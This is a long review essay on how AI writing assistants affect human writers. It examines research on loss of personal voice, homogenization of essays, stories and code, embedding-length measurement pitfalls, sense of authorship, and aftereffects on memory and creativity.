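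Even when the average change is small, a model can seriously alter a single claim. When Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" from a student's doubts about self-driving cars, it also reversed the student's reason. The student had argued that the advantages didn't outweigh the disadvantages. Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", yet still concluded that America is not ready for the cars. The feedback may have prompted some of the changes, but it is unlikely to have called for a self-contradictory argument. The reversal would barely affect word counts, so only a careful reader would catch it.

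### Making a model's draft sound like its writer

Writers can also let a model write the first draft and then revise it themselves, which researchers call post-editing. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can put their own style back into such a draft. The 81 participants each chose six kinds of text in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, a eulogy or an apology. They wrote two alone. For each of the other four, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into a draft of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

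Baumler and colleagues measured style with an embedding model trained to place texts by the same author close together. Participants' edits moved the drafts towards their unaided writing by 0.55 standard deviations and away from typical model text by 0.41. The drafts moved further towards the participant's own style than towards other participants' styles, so people weren't just making the text sound more human in general.

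Their edits were often very personal:

- One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another changed "assistance" to "help".
- "An amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" became "an amazing man".
- Some people switched to British spelling or added religious language, in one case from a traditional Church of England eulogy.
- Some removed dashes and other well-known signs of AI, while others added clichés of their own, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives".

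Even nonstandard punctuation and apparent typos brought the drafts closer to the participant's usual style.

But the edited texts remained much closer to model prose than to the participant's own writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. They were also closer to other participants' edited drafts than to anything the participant had written alone. Participants changed different things but left much the same things in place.

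The participants didn't seem to notice. On average, they rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the style measurements.

Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may look for well-known signs of AI, such as the word "delve", and miss broader patterns. Or they may notice those patterns and not care, because the measured features have little to do with what people mean by their own style. The participants had also supplied the details, so a eulogy that describes playing football with a brother may feel like its writer's own work even if a model worded it.

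These explanations may also account for why Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy users did notice a loss of voice. Those users were writing about a general question and could leave the ideas to the chatbot, whereas Baumler and colleagues' participants had to provide content and then edit specifically for style.

The study may underestimate how well people restored their style. It compared each edited draft with only two unaided texts, always of a different kind, so someone's condolence letter might be measured against their wedding vows. The participants also used invented details and never sent the texts to anyone. Editing any borrowed draft, even one written by a person, would leave some traces of the original, but the study had no drafts by other people for comparison. No friends or relatives judged whether the edited texts sounded like the writer, though they would be the audience for such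 texts.

For writing such texts in future, 58 of the 81 participants preferred to edit a model's draft, 20 preferred to write alone, and 3 would use the draft unchanged. Most found editing somewhat less work than writing. Those who preferred to write alone cared more than the others about originality, which they found lacking in the drafts, but were no more concerned about style.

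## Whether assisted writers become more alike

In Baumler and colleagues' study, the drafts that people edited resembled one another more than they resembled anything those people had written alone. To find out whether assistance makes writers more alike in general, researchers need a way to measure how much the texts in a group differ.

### Three ways to measure sameness

In an invented example, Rosa, Amir and their neighbour Lena each write to the landlord alone, and then let an assistant revise the message.

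| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | The heating is off and my daughter wears a coat. | The heating is off. Please arrange a repair. |
| Amir | I regret that our heating has failed again. | Our heating has failed again. Please arrange a prompt repair. |
| Lena | Heating off again. Fix it today. | The heating is off again today. Please arrange a repair this week. |

The most common measure is the average similarity between pairs of texts. For $n$ texts $d_1,\dots,d_n$, it is

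$$\bar S=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(d_i,d_j)$$

One measure of similarity is word overlap, which Welzel and Vincent also used. In the unassisted messages, Rosa and Amir share one of their 17 distinct words ("heating"), Rosa and Lena share two of 14, and Amir and Lena share two of 12, so the average overlap is 0.12. In the revised messages, the same pairs, in the same order, share 5 of 13, 8 of 12 and 6 of 16, and the average rises to 0.48. Most studies compare embeddings instead of words, but they average over pairs in much the same way.

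A second approach is to pick a feature of style and calculate its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Rosa's original averages 10 words per sentence, Amir's 8 and Lena's 3. The mean is 7, so the variance is (9 + 1 + 16)/3, or 8.7. After the revision, the three averages are 4, 5 and 6 words, and the variance falls to 0.7.

Researchers can also test how well a reader or a program can infer facts about writers from their text. Someone who knows that one of the three tenants has a child would pick Rosa at once from the original messages, but would have only a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly from the revised ones.

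These measures don't always agree. One person could write about heating, another about mould and a third about a broken lift, all in sentences of the same length. A group's style can also change without its members becoming more alike. If everyone's sentences grew by five words, the variance in sentence length would stay the same.

### Essays and stories

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports one of the first experiments. Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Writers had to ask the model for suggestions at least five times per essay. Each request brought up five possible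 continuations, and writers could reject them all. They made about nine requests per essay and accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, and the models supplied roughly a third of the text.

Padmakumar and He used another model to reduce each essay to about seven key points, then compared the points of essays on the same question. Their score, ROUGE-L, rises when two texts share more words in the same order. It averaged 0.154 for essays that people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the others, scoring about 8% higher than the unassisted ones. The significance test treats the essays' scores as independent, but each score comes from comparisons with other essays on the same question, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

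The two models contributed similar amounts of text, so accepting suggestions did not by itself make the essays alike. InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied than GPT-3's, which fits the evidence that post-training removes much of the variety in a model's output. The words people typed themselves stayed as varied as before.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested the effect of AI suggestions for ideas rather than wording. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times, and 88% of them asked at least once. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, before learning which writers had used AI.

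| Compared with stories written alone | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, out of 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" meant that a story suited its audience and might become a published book. The similarity scores of the unassisted stories spanned 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range.

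The benefits went mainly to people who had done poorly on a creativity test that involved naming ten words as different from one another as possible. When these people could use up to five AI ideas, raters found their stories up to 26.6% better written. The most creative writers gained little, and writers in general didn't rate their own stories any higher when they had access to AI.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by taking an idea from the model, but when many do so, readers get a narrower range of stories. The table also suggests that stories can get better without becoming more alike, since people who had five ideas available got higher ratings than people who had one, and their stories were no more similar to each other.

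De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared creative work made with and without generative AI. A shorter conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as $d = 0.334$, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random assisted piece would be more similar to the rest of its group than a random unassisted piece is to its own group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

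The effect was small but significant, it held up under different analyses, and publication bias did not explain it. It was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that there was no strong evidence of a difference between open-ended tasks, writing and visual art. The average combines results for lists of ideas, pictures and prose, so it isn't a good estimate for any one kind of writing. Few of the studies used work that people had produced outside an experiment.

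### The same texts after a model rewrites them

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) is the largest study of style. It covers more than 880,000 texts but combines two different kinds of evidence. In some parts of the study, models rewrote texts under controlled conditions, while in another the researchers followed published writing over time.

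The first rewriting experiment used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro revise them, with instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and compared the variance of the scores before and after revision. The table shows the change in variance for two of the instructions, calculated from the published figures.

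| Model | Abstracts, rephrase | Abstracts, correct grammar | Stories, rephrase | Stories, correct grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% (could be chance) | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Llama 3 | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

The variance fell in eleven of the twelve cases, and ten of those reductions were statistically significant. The range in the paper's summary, 21% to 50%, omits a significant reduction of 18%. The summary also omits the one case where variance rose, in which abstracts became less alike in complexity after Llama 3 corrected their grammar. One of the two published tests suggests that this increase was more than chance.

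Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models kept the meaning, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a similarity score above 0.95 with their originals. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because in Doshi and Hauser's study, which also used OpenAI embeddings, even an unassisted story and a random AI idea on the same topic scored about 0.83. A text could also score 0.95 despite the kind of change that Abdulhai and colleagues found, where one missing "perhaps" altered a student's opinion.

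This experiment is good evidence of how a model changes a collection of texts when it revises them all with the same instruction and the writers can't reject its changes. Real writers ask for different things and reject some of the changes, so the effect on their texts is probably smaller. The models are also several generations old.

### Guessing who wrote it

Sourati and colleagues next tested whether rewriting hides an author's traits. Using texts by people whose traits they knew, they trained programs called classifiers to predict a writer's age group, gender, political party, personality, empathy or moral values. They tested the classifiers on the original texts and then on versions that a model had rewritten. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how often a classifier's predictions are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

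| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |

The classifiers weren't much better than random guessing to begin with, so a drop of 0.05 to 0.09 removed between a third and a half of their advantage over guessing for most traits, and about 85% of it for age.

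The rewriting also made the classifiers more likely to mislabel authors as older, male or Democratic, and as having stronger moral concerns but less empathy. The shifts in age and party were the largest.

The classifiers were trained only on original texts, though, so some of their errors may come from the unfamiliar style of the rewritten ones. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might have found clues that these missed. Sourati and colleagues also checked directly whether known links between vocabulary and traits survived rewriting. In the originals, women used more words for negative emotions than men did, and this difference mostly disappeared. People who scored high on neuroticism still used more of these words after rewriting. Some of the links that the researchers count as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which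 made it statistically insignificant but means little in practice.

Losing such clues isn't always bad, as Sourati and colleagues acknowledge, because employers and governments can use them to discriminate or to watch people. But the loss is a problem for a psychologist who looks for signs of depression in patients' writing. A writer can also lose these clues without losing her voice, since a text may reveal nothing about her age or political party and still sound unmistakably like her.

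### Before and after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues examined 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 research abstracts to see whether published writing has become more uniform. The data run from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the news articles, which end in November 2023. In all three, the variance of writing complexity fell faster after ChatGPT's release than before it.

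These trends can't prove that ChatGPT was the cause. The abstracts had been growing more alike since 2018, although they did so faster after its release. Only the news articles showed a sudden drop at the release. The researchers used a detection program to estimate how much of the text was AI-generated each month, and found that this predicted later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news. The test for the stories looked back over 20 months in a series of only 83, which leaves little independent data. Even a reliable prediction would not rule out other causes, such as a change in who was posting.

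In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 proceedings of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. The writing has clearly changed. Given one paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, a classifier using only words such as "of", "across" and "while" could tell which was later about 86% of the time, compared with 58% for a similar split at 2014. Words have also become longer and the papers harder to read.

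Kosch and colleagues, however, find little sign of homogenization, mainly because vocabulary became more varied, with one measure rising 18.9% between the two periods. But that measure describes variety within each paper, so it could rise even if every author were drawing on the same larger vocabulary.

Their count of shared phrases is a better test. They drew 25 papers from each year, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and measured the share of four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers. The share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The increase is small, it began three conferences before any author could have used ChatGPT, and it disappeared in 2026, when AI use was presumably highest. The conference also nearly tripled in size over these years, replaced its page limit with a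 word limit in 2021, and published much more research on AI, so it would be hard to attribute even a clear trend to writing assistants.

Such a measure can easily go wrong. In an early version of the count, the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice, which the program had wrongly included in the authors' prose.

People may also converge at different rates. In *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025), both native and non-native English speakers who used GPT moved towards its style in their research abstracts. The trend was statistically significant among men who used it but not among women, which isn't enough to establish that the two groups differ.

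### When length looks like sameness

Many studies of trends compare embeddings, but *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that this method can make texts appear to converge when they have not. Its main example is an earlier study by Liu, which found that conservatives' comments in one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments in another changed far less.

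Liu and Shu made two versions of each of 20,000 comments, one cut to 10 words and the other to 150. The writers and topics were the same in both sets, but the average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones. That difference is eight times as large as the effect in the earlier study. Some embedding models place long texts close together regardless of topic.

The researchers then replaced every comment in the data with a random one of about the same length, from any month and either political side. This should have destroyed any real trend, but 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. The comments seemed to become more diverse as they shrank, so when they stopped shrinking, the break in the trend looked like homogenization.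 When the researchers corrected for length, the difference between the two sides disappeared.

On two technical question-and-answer sites, the same error arose in a simpler way. Answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release and therefore appeared more alike.

The length problem affects some findings far more than others. One of the three embedding models that Liu and Shu tested was hardly affected by length. Experiments are less vulnerable than trends, because random assignment makes the groups comparable at the outset. When Liu and Shu reanalysed Doshi and Hauser's stories, those written with AI ideas were still more alike, by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations depending on the model, but they were also 10% to 17% longer. In the model with the weakest design for this purpose, the effect after correcting for length was 0.21 standard deviations and just missed statistical significance ($p = 0.06$).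 Padmakumar and He's main result comes from shared words in summaries, and Kosch and colleagues cut their papers to equal length, so the criticism barely applies to either.

### Similar words, different ideas

Another objection is that texts can share wording without sharing ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that most studies of homogenization don't separate the two. He tried to separate them in 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026.

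He begins with a choice that hardly matters. Programmers often set a "seed", a number that makes the random steps in a program repeat exactly. Almost any number will do, but many choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used it. By May 2026 the share was 91.9%. It had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before the release, and rose by about 1.2 afterwards. (The paper's text says 0.92, but in its table that is the amount by which the monthly increase grew.)

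Burtch then compared programs written for the same contest in two ways. One measure compares the literal code, such as variable names, while the other uses embeddings that place programs close together if they take the same approach. The literal code became significantly more alike after ChatGPT's release, but the approaches did not.

The approaches may still have become less diverse. After ChatGPT's release, the monthly trend in the average distance between them shifted by −0.0007, with a plausible range of −0.0021 to 0.0006, which includes the shift of −0.0017 for the literal code. Burtch also adjusted the embeddings in a way that, as Liu and Shu found with the stories, can hide or even reverse a real effect. His second measure, of how many independent directions the programs vary in, avoids the riskier step of that adjustment. It fell for literal code but not for approaches, so it supports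 his conclusion better. But in contests where more of the code seemed to come from AI, the approaches were slightly more alike too.

Burtch argues that people converge on whatever they leave to the model. Contestants may tell an assistant which algorithm to use without saying how to load the data or what to call the variables. The programs became more alike mainly in such details, and the choice of machine-learning algorithms was unaffected. Contestants also have a strong reason to be original, since they are trying to beat one another.

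The explanation also applies quite well to prose. If Rosa tells an assistant exactly what to say, her letter may be phrased like many others but still make her own case. If she asks it what tenants usually complain about, her complaints may become standard too. In Padmakumar and He's study, the models supplied about 40% of the key points in a typical essay, and those points became more alike when writers used InstructGPT.

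College applicants show nearly the reverse of Burtch's pattern. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The vocabulary became more varied, while the ideas became more alike. Liu and Shu say that changes in length could distort this comparison, but Moon and colleagues found the same two changes in three controlled experiments when people used AI. Perhaps applicants leave more of the ideas to a model because they find it harder to think of a story about themselves than to choose an algorithm, though neither study tested this.

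### Better on average and more alike

Some sameness may be worth accepting if the average text gets better. How much variety a group loses depends on how many people use the same assistant, as Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, show with a simple formula. If a share $x$ of writers use it, the average difference between two texts is

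$$D(x)=(1-x)^2D_{HH}+2x(1-x)D_{HA}+x^2D_{AA}$$

Here $D_{HH}$ is the average difference between two unassisted texts, $D_{AA}$ is the average difference between two assisted texts, and $D_{HA}$ is the average difference between one of each. Suppose that $D_{HH}$ and $D_{HA}$ are both 0.60 and $D_{AA}$ is 0.40 (these figures are invented). The formula then reduces to $0.60-0.20x^2$. When half the writers use the assistant, variety falls only from 0.60 to 0.55. When the other half join them, it falls to 0.40. Average quality rises in proportion to the share of writers using the assistant, so the second half improve quality as much as the first but reduce variety by three times as much.

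Nguyen and colleagues tested this with short stories and scientific hypotheses. When AI was used, people rated the quality higher, and variety generally fell. Both changes were largest when the researchers assumed that people would copy the model's answer. When either the person or the model wrote the draft and the other finished it, the results were more varied than the copied answers but less varied than unassisted work.

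For much writing, better average quality is worth some loss of variety. A landlord who receives a clear repair request doesn't need it to differ from the last one. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of research on AI at work, makes a similar point about routine creative tasks, where raising the average may be the only aim. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the weaker writers caught up while the stronger ones did no worse, so readers looking for a single good story had more good ones to choose from.

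Less variety harms people who need the texts to differ. Sourati and colleagues, in an opinion piece that USC Dornsife summarizes, argue that groups solve problems better when their members think differently. That is plausible, but none of the experiments here tested whether groups with more uniform texts made worse decisions. Readers may not miss the variety. Raters found the college essays written after ChatGPT's release more creative, and the more varied vocabulary still influenced them when they considered many essays together. But admissions officers read those essays to tell applicants apart, and a higher average creativity rating doesn't help them do that.

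## Sense of authorship, memory and later unassisted writing

Writers notice whether a text feels like their own, even if they never find out how much it resembles other people's. That feeling depends less on how much of the text they typed than one might expect.

### Who feels like the author

In 2022, Lehmann and colleagues compared two ways of offering AI text and asked people how much they felt like the author. Each of the 18 participants wrote a birthday email and a holiday story on a phone in three ways: typing without AI, picking suggested phrases from a list, and letting GPT-2 write word by word, stopping it to make corrections. The ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 5.

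| | No AI | List of phrases | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per text | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Backspaces per text | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| "I was the author" | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| "The method influenced my wording" | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Satisfaction with the text | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |

(The statements are paraphrases.)

When GPT-2 generated continuous text, people pressed slightly more keys than they did without AI, many of them to delete what it had written, and felt least like authors. Picking suggestions from a list halved their typing, yet most still felt that the text was theirs. They thought both designs had influenced their wording about equally, so neither typing effort nor perceived influence on wording explains the difference in their sense of authorship.

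Lehmann and colleagues' explanation is that people who steered the continuous text were editing instead of drafting. That is probably part of the reason, but GPT-2 also went off topic. One participant complained that it kept suggesting "things that I didn't really want to tell". People who spend three minutes deleting details that don't belong to their own holiday will feel less like the author of what remains.

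Baumler and colleagues' participants, who had supplied the content of their drafts, noticed no loss of style, while Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy AI users noticed a loss of voice. Supplying the content may matter more to people than finding the words, but neither study varied the two separately.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) also measured ownership, in an experiment where 54 people wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or no tools. People who used the model felt the least ownership of their essays, and those who used no tools felt the most. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in their *Comment on* the study that these ratings may simply be accurate, since people who used the model had created less of the essay themselves.

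Satisfaction with an essay is also different from a sense of ownership over it. In the first session, the people who wrote without tools were less satisfied with their essays than the other two groups. Their satisfaction rose later but never reached that of the search engine group.

Nor is a strong sense of ownership proof that the assistant had little influence, as Bhat and colleagues' interviews about reactive writing showed.

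People's preferences also differ. For the birthday email, 14 of the 18 participants in Lehmann and colleagues' study preferred ordinary typing to both kinds of AI help, often because typing made it easier to include personal details. Another participant welcomed the help because it was hard to think of something new for everyone's birthday.

### A writer who noticed the patterns

Some people's feelings about AI text change as they see more of it. *Emergent AI-assisted discourse* (Jacob, Tata and Warschauer, 2023) describes Kailing (a pseudonym), a doctoral student from China at a university in Southern California. The researchers interviewed her four times, for about two hours in total, and studied her drafts and chat logs.

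At first, Kailing used ChatGPT at every stage. When she asked it for an entire research proposal, the result was short and incoherent, so she learned to plan each passage herself and give it detailed bullet points. ChatGPT turned these into prose, and she checked the claims against the literature and added the missing details. She rejected some of its wording even when she thought it better than hers, because "it wasn't my writing anymore".

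By the last interview, late that autumn, she relied on ChatGPT less. Whenever she asked for ideas about conversational agents, it suggested "interactive storytelling" and "adaptive learning". She had also begun to recognise its phrases, such as "harness", "cultural nuances" and "address the significant gap between A and B". She used to put some of its sentences directly into her work, but now she found colleagues and human writing assistants more useful.

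Kailing still used AI for one kind of help. She tended to begin consecutive sentences the same way, saying that past literature demonstrated one thing and then that previous literature also indicated another, so she pasted in her own text and asked for a paraphrase to see how else she could structure the sentences.

Kailing's case runs against the usual worry that heavy use of AI suggestions leads to heavier reliance. A single suggestion looks fresh, and only someone who has read hundreds can see how alike they are. But Jacob and colleagues chose Kailing because she was the most thorough and proficient user they knew, and most people may not read suggestions so closely.

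Jacob and colleagues also conclude that she kept her own voice. Their evidence is largely her own account, and they did not compare her assisted papers with anything she wrote alone. A paraphrase can bring in a lot of a model's style, so she may have removed phrases she recognised as the model's but missed other patterns. She was also using the paraphrases as a language learner might use a tutor's corrections. If she now varies her sentences without help, she has learned something from imitating the model.

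### When the imitation is wrong

Kailing found ChatGPT's language beautiful but not hers. Other people find that the suggestions neither suit them nor improve their writing. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans about tools such as autocorrect, grammar checkers and ChatGPT, and watched them respond to some of these. Many participants text friends in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own words and grammar. One said autocorrect changed her slang until the message made no sense. Another expected it to question "fleek" (from "on fleek", meaning perfect) and suggest "flake". She said the tools couldn't capture such expressions "because it wasn't built for us".

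Participants then spent three minutes writing gossip as if they were texting a best friend. The interviewer pasted the text into ChatGPT and asked for ten more sentences in the same tone and vernacular. One participant had written that a rapper's family was "being a lil sus about the whole thing". ChatGPT continued with "Suspicion central, for real" and "one of them thriller movies", and used "ain't" three times, though the participant hadn't used it.

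ChatGPT seems to have detected a dialect in the text and added its best-known features, instead of following the writer's own habits. The rewrite made the writer sound like a stereotype of a group, which is a different loss of voice from the typical one of sounding like everyone else.

The participants disagreed about what they wanted instead. One gave ChatGPT an "A for effort", though she wouldn't have written that way. Another compared its language to "old 70's movies" with Black characters and found the attempt almost disrespectful. Two others wanted the tools to be able to write AAVE. Many also valued AI for making their writing more professional. An assistant that imitates its users may therefore offend some of them, even if it restores the voice of others.

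With 13 people, the study can show this range of reactions but not how common each one is. Ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers recruited partly through the lead author's social networks. They also didn't interview speakers of other dialects, who may have similar complaints.

### What might remain afterwards

Suppose Rosa, the tenant, uses an assistant for every letter for a year, and then it stops working. She might have lost some skill and no longer be able to write a clear complaint. Or she might still be able to write as she used to, but now open with "I hope this message finds you well" out of habit. Or she might just be imitating a phrase she read in a suggestion that morning and will have forgotten by next month.

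Studies need different evidence to detect a loss of skill, imitation and a changed habit. To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to know how well a writer wrote before using AI suggestions, and how someone who got no help changed over the same period. To detect imitation, they have to compare the writer's new work with the suggestions the writer saw. A changed habit should persist after a long break but disappear when the writer is asked to write differently.

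### Recall and brain activity

The best-known study of lasting effects is Kosmyna and colleagues' essay-writing experiment, which held four sessions over four months. Three groups of 18 people took part in the first three sessions, and each group used the same tool, or no tool, throughout. The researchers recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals at the scalp. Eighteen people returned for the fourth session and switched conditions. Those who had used the language model wrote without it, and those who had written without tools used the model.

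People who used the model had significantly more trouble quoting accurately from their own essays than the search engine users or the people without tools, who did about equally well. This is probably the most solid result, and the simple explanation is that people remember a sentence better if they composed it. Someone whose friend had written the essay would have had the same trouble. The result doesn't show that anyone's memory got worse, although a student who can't recall her essay may not have learned much from it.

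Stanković and colleagues add that reciting a sentence tests memory for wording more than understanding. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

The EEG results are harder to interpret. Kosmyna and colleagues report that connectivity, which measures how closely the signals at different points on the scalp are linked, was strongest in people without tools and weakest in people with the model. Stanković and colleagues raise several objections:

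- The analysis counts connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer of these doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall.
- In one frequency range, the beta band, people with the model had more such connections than people without tools.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests and did not explain clearly how they corrected for this. Without any correction, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results by chance.
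- Weaker connectivity could reflect a different strategy, shifts of attention or lower motivation.

Even if the difference is real, people would be expected to do less of the mental work of writing while a model does some of it. The difference does not show what happens after the session.

Only the fourth session tested for effects that last after people stop using the model. The people who had given it up showed weaker brain connectivity in the alpha and beta bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues describe as under-engagement. But nobody had recorded these people writing unaided before they started using the model, so the result can't show a decline. The fourth session was also their first unaided essay in the study, while the unaided group had already written three. Everyone wrote about a topic they had seen before, and there was no comparison group that kept its tool.

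The report also contradicts itself about memory in that session. According to Stanković and colleagues, the results section reports better quotation scores for the people who had stopped using the model, while the discussion reports them for the people who had just started using it.

The study's sample was small, with 54 people overall and 18 in the session most relevant here. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a strict standard, but by the same formula, the more usual 80% chance would still require about 100 people.

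Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that scientists warned against reading too much into the experiment. The researchers' *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* asks journalists not to use words like "dumb", "brain rot" or "harm". That is fair, but the researchers' own summary somewhat encourages such language by saying that users of the model "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

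### Taking the assistant away

Experiments on creative ideas better test what remains after AI help ends, though they involve lists of ideas and puzzles, not prose style. In the first of two experiments in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), 460 people had two minutes per object to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as trousers as a makeshift flag. For the first three objects, some people saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding their own, and the rest got no help. Everyone then played a computer game for a minute and thought of uses for a new object without help.

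People who had seen finished ideas were about as original on the last object as people who had never had help. Those who had seen strategies were less original ($p = 0.009$), and the ideas within each person's list were more alike ($p = 0.017$). Ideas from different people in the strategy group also seemed more alike.

In the second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". GPT-4o gave some of them the answer and others only hints, such as related words. On two later puzzles without AI, people who had received hints were right 10.6 percentage points less often than people who had never had help (plausible range 2.7 to 18.6). The range should be somewhat wider, because the analysis appears to treat each person's two answers as if they came from two people.

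In both experiments, help that left the answer to the participant had the worse aftereffect, although one might hope such help would act as a scaffold. But a few minutes of hints are unlikely to have destroyed a skill. People without help had spent three rounds practising what the test required, while the others had practised working with hints. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people hadn't absorbed the strategies well enough to use them alone. They may have kept trying to follow a method they only half remembered. That would be a change of habit, perhaps a very brief one. The test came about a minute after the help ended, so we don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

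In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students for longer. Everyone worked alone on the first day. For the next five days, 31 did creative tasks with ChatGPT and 30 without it, and everyone worked alone again on days 7 and 30. One task was again to think of uses for an object. The table shows how similar the answers were in meaning, as measured by embeddings.

| | Never had ChatGPT | Had ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
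|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6 | 0.30 to 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Liu and colleagues' study had a baseline and a comparison group, so it could have detected a large loss of skill, but it found none. On day 6, the ChatGPT group's ideas had a total novelty score of 39.8, compared with 14.8 for the comparison group. On day 7, without ChatGPT, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, so the ChatGPT group had lost most of its advantage but had not fallen behind. Liu and colleagues report no difference in novelty on day 30 either, although one of their tables shows the former ChatGPT users significantly ahead ($p = 0.038$).

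*Creativity reverts and homogeneity persists* reports that the former ChatGPT users' answers were still more alike on day 30. A second measure, which counts shared strings of characters, gave the same result (2.34 compared with 1.45). If that is right, the students' answers kept some of their added similarity after the gain in creativity was gone.

The evidence for a lasting influence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.001 or less suggests. The gap in similarity between the two groups doubled from day 7 to day 30, although nobody used ChatGPT in the experiment during that time. A lasting influence would be more likely to fade than to grow. The students may have used ChatGPT on their own in those three weeks, or the two groups may have differed by chance on the last object, a sponge. The analysis also doesn't correct for answer length, which can affect similarity scores, as Liu and Shu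 showed with online comments. On the other task, inventing features for a product, the two groups' similarity scores were almost equal by day 7 (0.62 and 0.60), and nobody repeated that task on day 30.

Liu and colleagues write that the former users produced "AI-like responses". But they compared the students' answers with one another, not with ChatGPT's, so they can't tell whether the students were imitating it. If the effect is real, a change in how the students looked for ideas seems a better explanation, because they are unlikely to have kept copying remembered phrases for a month.

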